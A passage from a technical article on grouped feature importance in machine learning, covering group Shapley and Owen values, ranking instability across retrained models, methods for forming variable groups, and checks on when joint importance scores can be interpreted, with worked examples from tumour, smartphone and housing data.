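where $f_{-S}$ is the part of the model that uses the other variables. The variance of a sum contains only single variances and pairwise covariances, so $d(T)$ is zero for every set of three or more and there is no remainder, however strong the correlations. If a model gives the three copies equal weight, the pair gets 4/3 of a total of 2, and C gets 2/3, with or without grouping. A remainder under this payoff therefore does point to interactions, or to estimation error.

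It also follows that, under this payoff and in an additive model, a group's Shapley importance is the average of its GOPFI (entering first) and its GPFI (entering last). In Au and colleagues' simulation, where groups A and B were near-copies and C was separate, the ideal values for A, B and C are 4, 4 and 2, and the measured values were 4.12, 4.01 and 1.54. These put A and B well above C but don't show that A and B duplicate each other.

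Jullum and colleagues measured the gap between the two methods on ten simulated normal variables, divided into three or five groups. In models with no interactions between groups, the gap grew with the correlation. When the variables were independent, adding products of variables from different groups to a linear model produced no gap, as the formula implies. But with independent variables and more curved interactions, such as $ab + ab^2 + a^2b$, the gap was large. The formula gives zero there too, since each interaction involves only two variables. The gap must come from how the researchers computed the values, perhaps from noise in the simulated averages.

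### The Owen value

A Shapley value for a group does not divide the credit among the group's members. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, divides the payoff first among groups and then among each group's members, using the Shapley value both times. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent description of the Owen value as a member's average marginal contribution over only those orders that keep the members of each group next to one another.

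Four of the copies' six possible orders keep A and B together: ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. A comes first in one of these, B in one and C in two, so their Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's Shapley value, as *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) shows from the two-step definition. If every group has one member, the Owen value is the ordinary Shapley value.

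Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, recommend the Owen value for dividing $R^2$ when the variables come in groups fixed beforehand. In the running example, V1 and V2 each still get 0.258 when they are grouped together, because no variable outside the group shares their information.

Where groups do overlap, the result depends on how the variables are grouped. Grouping B with C instead of with A would double A's share from 1/4 to 1/2 without changing the data or the model. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that current SHAP software includes the Owen value, and that its usefulness depends critically on how the user defines the groups.

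### Rankings that change between training runs

All of these values describe an ideal model, which gives V1 and V2 a weight of 0.368 each, but a real training run may weight them unequally. If a run gives V1 a weight of 0.5 and V2 a weight of 0.237, the expected loss rises by only 0.0035, on an outcome with a variance of 2. V1's permutation score is then 0.50 and V2's is 0.11. A run that swapped the two weights would have the same loss and the opposite ranking. The pair's joint permutation score is 1.04 in both of these unequal models, almost the same as the 1.03 of the ideal one.

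Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, built a theorem on this kind of disagreement. They consider three properties that a ranking of variables might have:

- It is faithful to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever the model's score for $j$ is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if, for every pair, it places one variable above the other.

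They also assume that for any two variables $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher. They call this the Rashomon property.

The theorem is that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must place one of the two variables first, say $j$. If the ranking is also stable, it places $j$ first for every model. But $k$ scores higher than $j$ in some model, and a ranking faithful to that model must place $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

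The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and the proof doesn't need completeness. A ranking faithful to one model must place $j$ above $k$, a ranking faithful to the other must place $k$ above $j$, and stability requires the same ranking to do both. A ranking that declares a tie also fails, because it does not place $j$ above $k$ for the model that scores $j$ higher. There is a real three-way choice between faithfulness, stability and completeness only under a weaker definition, where a faithful ranking must not contradict a model but may leave the order of two features open. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker sense later, when they count a tie as perfectly faithful. In an appendix they concede that the conflict between models is "just the definition of the Rashomon property".

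Caraker and colleagues prove that if two variables are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, models must disagree about their order, and each order has a probability of one half. Real variables are rarely interchangeable, so it matters how often real models disagree.

They tested this on the tumour data with 50 gradient-boosted models (XGBoost), in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and ranked the variables by mean absolute SHAP value. Worst perimeter and worst area, with a correlation of 0.98, changed places in 48% of comparisons between runs. Mean area and mean concave points (a measure of dents in the outline of a nucleus), with a correlation of 0.82, changed places in 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, all three correlated pairs kept their order in every run, because one variable in each pair clearly mattered more. A ranking is unstable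 when variables are both correlated and about equally important, so the paper's subtitle is too broad in attributing the instability to collinearity alone.

Part of the instability arose because each of the 50 runs also used a different split of the data. With the split fixed, the number of pairs that changed order in more than 10% of cases fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. When Caraker and colleagues also turned off the random sampling inside XGBoost, all 50 models were identical. Someone explaining one deployed model therefore has a single fixed ranking, and the instability matters only when they retrain the model or read the ranking as a fact about tumours.

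On the same data, permutation importance did worse than SHAP, with 396 unstable pairs against 180. This fits the first section's finding that single-variable permutation scores on these tumours were close to chance.

In a survey of 77 public data sets, 52 had at least one correlated pair whose order changed in more than 10% of 20 runs. Data sets with many variables almost always qualify because one such pair is enough, even if neither variable matters much. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 variables and 93% for the rest.

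The effect can change the explanation an individual receives. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income variables and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal would have depended on which model the lender used.

### The predicted size of the imbalance

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how lopsided a single boosted model becomes. Whichever of two correlated variables the first tree splits on takes the signal that they share. That leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other's variance, where $\rho$ is their correlation. From this they assume that over $T$ trees the early variable gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and the other gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits. Dividing one count by the other gives

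$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9 the ratio should be 5.3, and it should grow without limit as the correlation approaches 1. In the paper's experiments, the ratio of splits at 0.9 was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The paper therefore fits a corrected version, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, with $\alpha$ about 0.6 for trees that make a single split, so the ratio can never exceed about 2.5.

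Their result for the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, is also too strong. They give an infinite ratio at any positive correlation because, they argue, the lasso keeps one variable from each correlated group. In the running example, a lasso with a light penalty and plenty of data would keep both V1 and V2, with equal weights. For random forests, which train their trees independently, the predicted ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

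Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The $1/(1-\rho^2)$ ratio depends on the split counts, which they entered as axioms. The Lean proof shows that the ratio follows from those counts, but it cannot show that XGBoost produces them. Formalizing the proofs also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms that had been missed in informal reading.

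### Averaging over many models

Their remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), is to train many models with different random seeds and average each variable's importance over them. This changes only the explanation, not the deployed model. In simulations with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate at which correlated variables changed places in the importance ranking from 16–19% to 3–4%.

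Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so a tie requires a rule. For each pair, Caraker and colleagues take the difference between the two scores in each of $M$ models and compute

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average difference and $s$ is its standard deviation across models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, they report the variables as tied. They read a larger $Z$ as meaning that a single model would reverse the order at most 2.5% of the time, but that is a mistake. By their own formula the reversal rate depends on $Z/\sqrt{M}$, so a pair that just passes with 25 models would still change places in about 35% of single runs. The test shows that the average order is reliable, which says little about any one model.

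The averages can also stabilize slowly. For worst perimeter and worst area, the rate of reversals was 45% with one model, 45% with averages of ten and 30% with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report zero for averages of 50, but they trained only 50 models, so they had no second average to compare. Their formula for the number of models needed gives about 120 for this pair.

A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), attributes most of the improvement to the models being independent. Its evidence is strongest when relationships are linear and correlation is high.

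Neither averaging nor grouping ranks V1 against V2, because averaging gives them equal scores and grouping gives them a single joint score. Caraker and colleagues therefore advise reporting a correlated group's total importance and describing its members as interchangeable.

Averaging makes each variable's share of the divided credit steadier but no larger, so V1 and V2 would tie at 0.258 each and both would still rank below V3. Adding up the averaged scores recovers most of the credit here, but a sum of absolute SHAP values overstates a group's effect if its variables' effects mostly cancel, as those of age and medication do in Bosschieter and colleagues' example.

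Groups show the same instability when they are redundant with each other. Au and colleagues repeated a search on 100 random subsamples of their simulated data, each time starting with the best single group and adding others as long as they helped. Group A came first 46 times and its near-copy B came first 54 times. The search then added C every time, and the mean squared error fell from about 1.2 to 0.2. It added the remaining group in only 15 runs, even though the threshold for an improvement was very low. The order of A and B was nearly random, and only merging them into one group would remove this instability.

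## How the groups are chosen

Groups A and B in that simulation were easy to merge because Au and colleagues had built them as near-copies. With real data, the analyst has to decide which variables belong together, and the decision changes the scores. Knowledge-driven grouping uses prior knowledge about the variables, such as which instrument recorded them. Data-driven grouping uses an algorithm, usually one that puts correlated variables together.

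### Groups from knowledge of the data

Some groups come from how the columns were built. A variable with several categories, such as blood type, usually enters a model as columns of zeros and ones, one for each category except a reference category. Au and colleagues simulated two equally important variables with four categories each. Each variable raised the outcome by 5 unless it was in category 1. They left one variable whole and split the other into columns for categories 2, 3 and 4.

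Shuffling the whole variable gave a score of 2.63. Shuffling the three columns separately gave 2.45, 1.00 and 1.71, and created rows that belonged to two categories at once. Shuffling them together gave 2.65, close to the other variable's score. The separate scores also depend on the arbitrary choice of reference category. If the reference were category 2, the best model would need only the column for category 1, and the other two columns would score zero. The joint score would not change, because the model's predictions would be the same.

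The same reasoning applies to lagged copies of one series, such as yesterday's and today's body weight in Altmann's example, and to readings from one sensor, which a laboratory usually gets together or not at all. Grouping features by body system or brain region depends more on judgement.

### Personality from smartphone records

In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) used groups of this last kind. An app recorded 624 volunteers' calls, music, locations and app use for 30 days. The team computed 15,692 variables from the records and kept 1,821. Many describe nearly the same behaviour, such as the average daily use of weather apps on weekdays, at weekends and overall. The team took six classes of behaviour from earlier research and used them to predict scores on a personality questionnaire.

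Au and colleagues reanalysed the data with five of the classes, training random forests to predict conscientiousness, the tendency to be reliable and orderly. The table shows each class's scores, as reductions in mean squared error, and their spread over ten rounds of training and testing. Shapley importance in the table uses the GOPFI payoff.

| Class | GPFI | GOPFI | Shapley | LOGO | LOGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
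| App usage | 0.028 ± 0.005 | 0.032 ± 0.009 | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.011 ± 0.019 | 0.041 ± 0.069 |
| Overall phone usage | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.007 ± 0.011 | 0.012 ± 0.008 | 0.009 ± 0.014 | 0.032 ± 0.080 |
| Communication | 0.001 ± 0.003 | 0.000 ± 0.008 | 0.004 ± 0.006 | 0.001 ± 0.010 | 0.008 ± 0.070 |
| Music | 0.002 ± 0.002 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | 0.001 ± 0.006 | 0.001 ± 0.012 | −0.019 ± 0.074 |
| Mobility | −0.002 ± 0.001 | −0.002 ± 0.011 | 0.000 ± 0.003 | 0.000 ± 0.006 | −0.011 ± 0.075 |

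App usage ranks first on every score, but some scores support this better than others. The permutation scores show that the trained forests relied on app usage far more than on any other class. In the refitted scores, it leads overall phone usage by only 0.002 (LOGO) and 0.009 (LOGI), much less than the spreads of those scores. Part of the LOGI spread probably comes from differences between test sets that affect every class alike, so the ranking may be more reliable than the spread suggests. Still, a forest trained without app usage did only about 2% worse.

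The result also holds only for conscientiousness. Stachl and colleagues trained models on all 64 combinations of their six classes and estimated how much each class added to $R^2$, averaged over the five broad personality traits. Communication added the most, at 0.027, followed by app usage at 0.014 and day- and night-time activity at 0.013. Au and colleagues left out this last class. It overlaps with the others, since a call at night is both communication and night-time activity, so basing groups on earlier research still involves choices.

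### Adding one group at a time

Someone planning a new study might ask which classes to collect first. Au and colleagues answer this with a sequential procedure:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a model on each group alone, and keep the group with the highest LOGI score if it beats a chosen threshold.
3. Train a model on the kept group plus each remaining group in turn. Keep the best addition if it improves the score by more than the threshold.
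4. Repeat step 3 until no addition helps enough, then start again with a new random split.

The search was run on 100 splits of the smartphone data with a threshold of 0.01. It chose app usage first in 82 splits, with an average test error of 0.519, and overall phone usage first in the other 18, with 0.526. In 73 splits it combined the two, for an average error of 0.513. In nine it then added music, for an error of 0.508.

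Au and colleagues suggest, based on this last step, that music predicts conscientiousness only when combined with other classes. Nine splits out of 100 is weak evidence for that, especially since leaving music out of the full model raised the error by only 0.001. The average errors also come from different sets of splits, so they are not strictly comparable.

The search can miss groups that help only in combination. If each of the two coins from the first section were a group, neither would beat the threshold alone, and the search would stop without selecting any group. Training a model on every combination of groups, as Stachl and colleagues did, avoids this, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra group.

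### Groups from the correlations

When nobody knows how the variables relate, an analyst can group them by their correlations. scikit-learn's tumour example, in which no single variable seemed to matter, continues with a recipe for this:

1. Compute the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between every pair of variables. It compares the ranks of the values, so a relationship that always rises counts in full even if it is curved, like that between a nucleus's radius and its area.
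2. Turn each correlation into a distance, $1 - |\rho|$. Copies are at distance 0 and unrelated variables at distance 1.
3. Start with every variable in its own cluster and repeatedly merge two clusters. Ward's method, used here, picks the merger that adds least to the spread within clusters. The result is a tree, in which each merger has a height that reflects how far apart the two clusters were.
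4. Choose a threshold and cut the tree there. Variables that merged at or below it form a cluster.
5. Keep one variable from each cluster and train a new model on those.

The developers chose a threshold of 1 by looking at the tree, and kept the first variable in each cluster. The new forest's accuracy was 0.97, the same as with all 30 variables. The test set had 143 tumours, so each forest must have classified 138 or 139 correctly.

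That is weaker support for the recipe than it seems. Wolberg and colleagues had reached 97.5% with only three of the variables, so many ways of shortening the list would probably have worked as well.

### Moving the threshold

The running example shows how much the groups can depend on the cut height. The rank correlation of V1 and V2 is about 0.89, so they merge at a height of 0.11. The other ten variables are independent, so each is at distance 1 from all the rest. Ward's method merges these ten variables, and clusters of them, at a height of exactly 1.

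| Threshold | Clusters | Joint permutation scores | Variance accounted for by one variable per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Twelve single variables | V1 0.27, V2 0.27, V3 0.72 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | V1 with V2, ten single variables | Pair 1.03, V3 0.72 | 1.93 |
| 1 | V1 with V2, the other ten together | Pair 1.03, the other ten 2.88 | 0.85 |

If the threshold is too low, V1 and V2 stay in separate clusters and each lowers the other's measured importance. A threshold that is too high groups unrelated variables. At a threshold of 1, keeping only V1 and V3 discards three independent variables that matter and loses more than half of the variance that the full set explains. In a real sample, chance correlations would move some mergers just below 1 and others just above, so the clusters at that threshold would be partly random. A threshold that worked for the tumour data therefore can't be assumed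 to work for other data.

No threshold helps with dependence that pairwise correlations don't capture. Du and colleagues give the example of a variable $U$ and its square. If $U$ is symmetric around zero, the rank correlation between them is zero, so the clustering would treat them as unrelated. Au and colleagues also point out that statistical similarity may not match any grouping that experts find meaningful.

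Knowledge-based groups can fail in the opposite way by leaving substitutes in different groups. Sorting the tumour variables by property, for example, would put the three measures of radius in one group and the three measures of perimeter in another. Checking the correlations between groups before scoring them would reveal such splits.

### Keeping one variable or scoring the whole cluster

After clustering, an analyst can keep one variable from each cluster, or keep all the variables and shuffle each cluster together. If the analyst keeps only V1 from its cluster and retrains the model, V1 scores 0.98, close to the pair's joint score of 1.03. Keeping one variable per cluster makes individual scores easy to compute and compare, and leaves fewer variables to measure.

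If the analyst keeps one variable from each cluster and refits, the scores describe the new model, not the one the analyst set out to explain. A reader may credit the kept variable with a signal that a dropped one carries just as well. Taking the first variable in each cluster makes the choice depend on the order of the columns. Au and colleagues describe a gene expression study that instead used a statistical test to pick informative representatives, but such a test might pass over a slightly weaker variable that is cheaper to measure or closer to the cause.

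Scoring the whole cluster keeps the original model and all its information but loses detail. The score of 1.03 does not show whether both variables matter, whether one would be enough, or whether they raise or lower the prediction.

### Combining a group into fewer variables

Principal component analysis offers a compromise between one variable and all of them. It replaces a group with weighted sums of its variables, called components. The first component is the sum that varies most, for a fixed total of squared weights. Each later one varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with those before it. For V1 and V2 the components are

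$$P_1 = \frac{V_1 + V_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{V_1 - V_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The best model's term, $0.368(V_1 + V_2)$, equals $0.521\,P_1$. The permutation score of $P_1$ is therefore $2 \times 0.521^2 \times 1.9$, or 1.03, which is the whole joint score, and $P_2$ scores zero.

This works because V1 and V2 affect the outcome in the same way. In Ableidinger's simulation with covariances of 0.5 and 0.1, the model relied instead on the difference between them. $P_1$ has 95% of the inputs' variance but accounts for only 9% of the outcome's variance, while $P_2$ accounts for 80%. Principal component analysis ignores the outcome, so an analyst who kept only the first component would lose almost nine tenths of the signal.

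Components are also hard to interpret. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (2024) points out that they have no units and that each original variable contributes to several of them.

Training on components may also make a model less accurate. Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, avoids this by leaving the trained model $f$ alone and using components only to examine it. If $T$ converts the variables into components and $T^{-1}$ converts them back, the model can be written as a function of the components:

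$$g = f \circ T^{-1}$$

To score a component, the analyst shuffles it across rows, converts the rows back to the original variables and runs the original model. Shuffling all of a group's components, using the same row order for all of them, is the same as shuffling the group, so the component scores split the group's joint score into parts. In a linear model, the parts add up exactly to the joint score because the components are uncorrelated.

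Brenning applied this to a random forest that recognizes rock glaciers, slowly creeping masses of ice-rich ground, at 1,000 sites in the Chilean Andes. The model used six measures of terrain and 40 measures of texture from satellite images. The texture variables were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with terrain (0.32 at most), so he computed components for texture separately.

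The texture variables had very low scores individually, but the first two texture components ranked near the top. The first is roughly an average of all 40 texture variables and measures how striped the ground looks. The second is high where the stripes form no coherent, repeated pattern. The most important variable was the slope of the ground. The retraining results were consistent with these rankings, as accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.759 without the texture variables and to 0.696 without the terrain variables.

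### Looking inside an important group

Shapley values for the single variables are one way to find which members of a group are responsible for a high joint score. In a simulation by Au and colleagues, a group of six variables had a Shapley importance of about 1.1, and the single-variable values correctly attributed it equally to two of the six. If the six had been redundant, the values would only have split the importance among them.

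The combined features effect plot, from the same paper, shows the direction of a group's effect. It uses a version of principal component analysis that finds weighted sums related to the outcome and gives most variables a weight of zero. Suppose the weighted sum is $0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.5x_3$, and one row has the values 1, −1 and 2. The analyst copies those three values into every row, leaves the other variables alone and averages the model's predictions. That average is the height of one point on the plot, and the weighted sum, 0.7, is its horizontal position. Repeating this for every row gives a cloud of points rather than a single curve, because rows with different values can have the same weighted sum.

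Au and colleagues tested the plot on 100 simulated data sets in which the outcome rose with a weighted sum of five variables out of 50, and their version recovered the rising trend. An analysis that ignored the outcome gave a flat average trend, because it put weight on variables that were highly correlated with each other instead of those that affected the outcome. An older plot based on ordinary principal components showed a falling trend in almost half of the data sets. Some of those reversals may have arisen only because the sign of a component is arbitrary.

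In the smartphone data, the plot for app usage highlighted four measures of how often people used weather apps. People who used them more had higher predicted conscientiousness, which Au and colleagues think may reflect a habit of preparing for bad weather. The average prediction changed by only about 0.03, while people's scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.75. Au and colleagues intend such plots to suggest hypotheses for further study, and this one does not explain why app usage ranked first.

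### Groups chosen after seeing the scores

An analyst can also choose groups that give the answer they want. In the running example, V1 and V2 together score 1.03, more than V3's 0.72. Someone who wanted V3 to look more important could find a reason to group it with V4, and that pair would score 1.44. The twelve variables can be grouped in more than four million ways, and a reader who sees only one grouping can't tell how many the analyst tried.

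One safeguard is to fix the groups before computing any scores, as Au and colleagues require for their methods. This is easier to check when the groups are classes from earlier research, like those in the smartphone study. Clustering can also meet the requirement, since it uses only the inputs and not the outcome, but the analyst has to fix the distance, the merging method and the threshold beforehand too. Choosing a threshold by eye, as in the tumour example, would let an analyst who already knows the scores adjust the groups in response.

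The other safeguard is to report scores for several levels of the cluster tree instead of a single cut. *Triplot* (2021) introduces a tool that does this for people who don't know the data well enough to define groups in advance. It draws the cluster tree next to the importance of each merged group, for a whole data set or a single prediction.

In the running example, such a plot would show V1 and V2 at 0.27 each and their pair at 1.03. A pair score so far above the sum of the individual scores suggests that the variables share a signal. An analyst could emphasize one level while still showing readers the others. However, the plot would show only groups in the tree, and a different distance or merging method could produce a different tree. Reporting every level also involves many comparisons, so it requires error control over the whole tree.

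## When a joint score is easier to interpret, and when it misleads

The pair V1 and V2 is an easy group to score. Shuffling it gives 1.03. Removing it and retraining gives 0.516, as does training a model on the pair alone. These scores are consistent because the pair shares no information with the other ten variables, does not interact with them, and contains two variables that affect the outcome in the same direction. Real groups rarely have all these properties. This section covers six conditions that make a joint score easier to interpret, most of which an analyst can check with a few extra calculations.

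### Groups that are nearly independent of each other

If a group's variables are independent of the variables outside it, shuffling the group creates only rows that could have occurred, so the model does not have to extrapolate. Conditional shuffling would draw replacement values from the same distribution, so the plain and conditional scores are equal. For the best possible model and squared error, the conditional score is twice the score from refitting without the group (LOGO), so the joint permutation score (GPFI) should also be twice the LOGO score, even if the group interacts with the other variables.

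An analyst can therefore compare half the GPFI with LOGO. The table shows this comparison for three sets of results from Au and colleagues.

| Data | Group | GPFI | Half of GPFI | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A | 2.64 | 1.32 | −0.01 |
| Simulation | B (near-copy of A) | 2.57 | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| Simulation | C (independent) | 1.75 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Birth weight | Mother's weight | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
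| Birth weight | Uterine irritability | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Heat value of fuel | Near-infrared spectrum | 30.51 | 15.26 | 8.34 |

Group C passes because the gap between 0.88 and 1.01 is smaller than the spread of its LOGO score. Groups A and B fail completely because the trained model uses both, but a retrained model needs only one. The two birth weight groups match closely, although with only 189 births this is partly luck. The near-infrared spectrum fails, probably because the ultraviolet-visible spectrum can replace part of it.

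Groups do not have to be perfectly independent for a joint score to be easy to interpret. Suppose that each of two groups affects the outcome through a single total, and that the two totals are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation $r$. Each group's GPFI is 2 whatever the correlation, and its LOGO score is $1-r^2$. A correlation of 0.3 lowers the LOGO score only from 1 to 0.91, and 0.5 lowers it to 0.75. At 0.9 it is 0.19, and the two scores measure very different things.

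Au and colleagues recommend shuffling when the groups are almost uncorrelated, because it is faster, and refitting when they are correlated. Most data sets have far fewer groups than variables, so refitting once per group is often feasible.

### Interactions that stay inside the groups

A group's joint score counts an interaction among its members once, but an interaction between two groups counts in full towards both groups' scores.

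In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) use the model $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ with independent, mean-zero variables. When all three variables equal 1, each has a Shapley value of 1. Sivill and Flach object that setting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ to zero would lower the prediction by 2, twice as much as setting $X_1$ to zero. They would therefore score $X_2$ and $X_3$ as one group, with a value of 2.

Grouping $X_2$ with $X_3$ also makes permutation scores add up. If each variable has variance 1, shuffling everything raises the loss by 10. $X_1$ scores 2 and the group scores 8, which total 10. If $X_1$ is grouped with $X_2$ instead, that group scores 10 and $X_3$ scores 8. These total 18 because both scores include the whole interaction between $X_2$ and $X_3$.

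Sivill and Flach also give an algorithm that finds such groups. It merges two sets of variables if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by more than a threshold. The number of checks this takes grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. Each resulting group contributes the same amount whatever order the groups enter in, so its Shapley value is its own score. The algorithm's weakness is the threshold. A random forest usually learns at least slight interactions between many variables, so a low threshold could put nearly all of them in one group.

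For groups fixed beforehand, a natural check is to compare LOGO with LOGI, the gain from training on the group alone. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, call the difference the cooperative impact:

$$\Psi(J, -J) = v(\text{all}) - v(J) - v(-J)$$

Here $v$ is the variance that the best model using those variables explains, and $-J$ is the variables outside the group. They prove that $\Psi$ is zero if the group is independent of the other variables and does not interact with them.

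A difference of zero does not prove that both conditions hold. In a counterexample from König and colleagues, the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$ and the two variables have a correlation of 0.5. Each variable alone accounts for exactly half of the outcome's variance, and together they account for all of it, as if they were independent and did not interact. The correlation makes them partly redundant, which lowers $\Psi$, but the interaction raises $\Psi$ by the same amount.

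The halving test detects the problem here. The outcome's variance is 10.5, so each variable's refitted score is 5.25, whereas half of its permutation score of 17 is 8.5. Comparing all three scores is therefore safer.

König and colleagues separate the two effects by training another model that allows interactions within each group but not between groups. Whatever the unrestricted model explains beyond this one can come only from interactions between groups, and in their example that is 26% of the variance. The method needs three additional models for each group, however large the group is.

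They applied it to the median house prices of 20,433 Californian districts. Longitude and latitude had the highest refitted scores, mostly because of interactions. Ocean proximity was useful on its own but scored low, because the coordinates already show how close a district is to the sea. Grouping these three variables as location would put the redundancy, and probably much of the interaction, inside the group.

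### Similar correlation inside each group

Au and colleagues tested what happens when groups are independent of one another but some are more tightly correlated inside than others. They simulated 1,000 rows with four groups of ten variables. Each of the first three groups added the same expression to the outcome:

$$3x_3^2 - 4x_5 - 6x_7$$

A further term, $5x_9$, applied only for some values of $x_8$. The fourth group had no effect. They trained random forests and support vector machines and repeated the experiment 500 times.

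When the correlation inside every group was about 0.9, all the scores showed equal importance for the first three groups and none for the fourth. The researchers then kept the correlation at about 0.9 in the first and fourth groups but lowered it to about 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Among the first three groups, those with lower correlation now scored lower. With random forests, the third group's permutation scores were on average less than half the first group's. The fourth group still scored close to zero, so high correlation did not make a useless group look important.

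Au and colleagues conclude that none of the scores reflects the groups' true importance. But part of the drop is correct, because a joint score includes the covariances between the members' contributions. Two variables, each with variance 1 and weight 1, have a joint score of 4 if they are independent and 7.6 if their correlation is 0.9. In this simulation, even with an ideal model, the least correlated group would have scored only about 80% as high as the most correlated group, although the same expression describes both groups' contributions.

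The rest of the drop occurs because trees choose their splits one variable at a time. In a tight group, every column, even one with no effect, is a proxy for the whole group. Leaving aside the $x_9$ term, a column with no effect in the tightest group has a covariance of about −8.5 with the outcome, compared with −5.9 for $x_7$, the most influential column in the loosest group.

The tight group also has more good candidates for each split. If the forest picks 13 of the 40 variables at random for a split, they will include at least one column from the tight group 99% of the time, but the loose group's $x_7$ only a third of the time.

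Au and colleagues counted which variable each tree split on first. Each column in the most correlated group, even if it had no effect, was chosen more often than any column in the other groups. The influential columns in the least correlated group were rarely chosen. Nicodemus and colleagues had found the same preference for correlated variables when a forest chose its first split from three or eight candidates. Each split leaves fewer rows for the next one, so a tree can run out of rows before it has learned the effects of the least correlated group. The forest then underestimates those effects, and shuffling the group raises its error less than it should.

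The distortion was milder for the support vector machine, and refitted scores were less sensitive to it than permutation scores. Refitting does not remove the distortion, because the retrained model learns in the same way. One useful check is to score the groups with two different kinds of model. If the ranking changes, it depends on how the models learn as well as on the data. Au and colleagues trained their models on individual variables without using the group structure, so grouping the scores afterwards could not change what the models had learned.

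### Groups of comparable size

A group of fifty variables has more chances to contain a useful one than a group of two. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore divide the joint score by the number of variables in the group:

$$\frac{1}{|J|}\,\text{GPFI}_J$$

Gregorutti and colleagues divide a group's score by the number of variables in the group. They argue that if two groups have nearly the same score, one would select the smaller first, to keep the model small. If the variables are independent and their effects add up, the adjusted score is also the average of the individual scores. They call their divisor heuristic and leave the best choice open. Valentin and colleagues use the same adjustment by default. Group sizes can be very unequal, as in the aircraft landing data when the groups are time scales. A curve with 512 measurements has 256 wavelet coefficients at the finest scale and one at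 the coarsest.

A simulation by Au and colleagues shows a drawback of dividing a group's score by its size. The outcome was $2x_1 + 2x_3 + 2x_7$ plus noise, and all eight variables were independent. One group contained $x_1$ to $x_6$ and the other contained $x_7$ and $x_8$.

| Group | Variables with an effect | Shapley importance | Divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $x_6$ | 2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
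| $x_7$ and $x_8$ | 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The larger group carries twice as much information, but dividing by size ranks it second. The divided score measures how concentrated the information is.

Dividing a joint score by the number of variables in the group can undo the benefit of scoring correlated variables jointly, and it penalizes redundant groups most, which are the ones joint scoring is meant to help. Half of the 1.03 for V1 and V2 is 0.52, which puts the pair below V3's 0.72 again. A group of ten such variables would drop from 1.08 to 0.11, although any one of them alone would score 0.98.

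The need for the adjustment also depends on whether the analyst computes the score on training or test rows. If a group is unrelated to the outcome and to every other variable, shuffling it does not change the distribution of the test rows, so its expected score there is zero however many columns it has. On training rows, a large group of this kind can build up a positive score because the model may have fitted noise in each column.

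Whether to divide a group's joint score by the number of variables in the group depends on whether each variable costs extra to measure. A laboratory that pays for each test separately may want to know how much each test adds on average, while one that gets a whole spectrum from a single scan wants the undivided score. If the two versions rank the groups differently, readers need to see both.

### A group that stands for one thing

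A joint score is easier to use if the group has a name that people would recognize without seeing the data. In the landing study, a single wavelet coefficient of the airspeed curve would mean little to a pilot, but all the curve's coefficients together represent airspeed. By contrast, nothing connects V3 and V4 except an analyst's decision to group them.

A joint score is usually easier to interpret when someone could act on the group as a unit. For example, a hospital can buy or cancel a scanner, and a researcher can decide not to collect location data. If nobody could collect, drop or check the variables together, it is hard to say what decision their joint score would inform.

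Grouping variables by name can also separate ones that belong together. König and colleagues studied 6,496 wines, with ten chemical and physical measurements and a quality rating for each. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own, but its refitted score was close to zero because it shared most of its contribution with volatile acidity. An analyst who treats the two as separate properties would conclude that citric acidity is irrelevant. A single acidity group would be just as easy to name and closer to independent of the remaining variables.

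### Effects that do not cancel

A joint score is easiest to interpret when the variables in a group affect the outcome in the same direction. Bosschieter and colleagues tested their score for additive models on two variables, $x$ and $z$, varying the correlation between them while the outcome depended only on $x$. With no correlation, $x$ had all the importance. As the correlation grew, importance shifted from $x$ to $z$ until each had half, but the joint score stayed the same. The joint score is reliable here, but the individual scores depend on how the model happens to split the signal.

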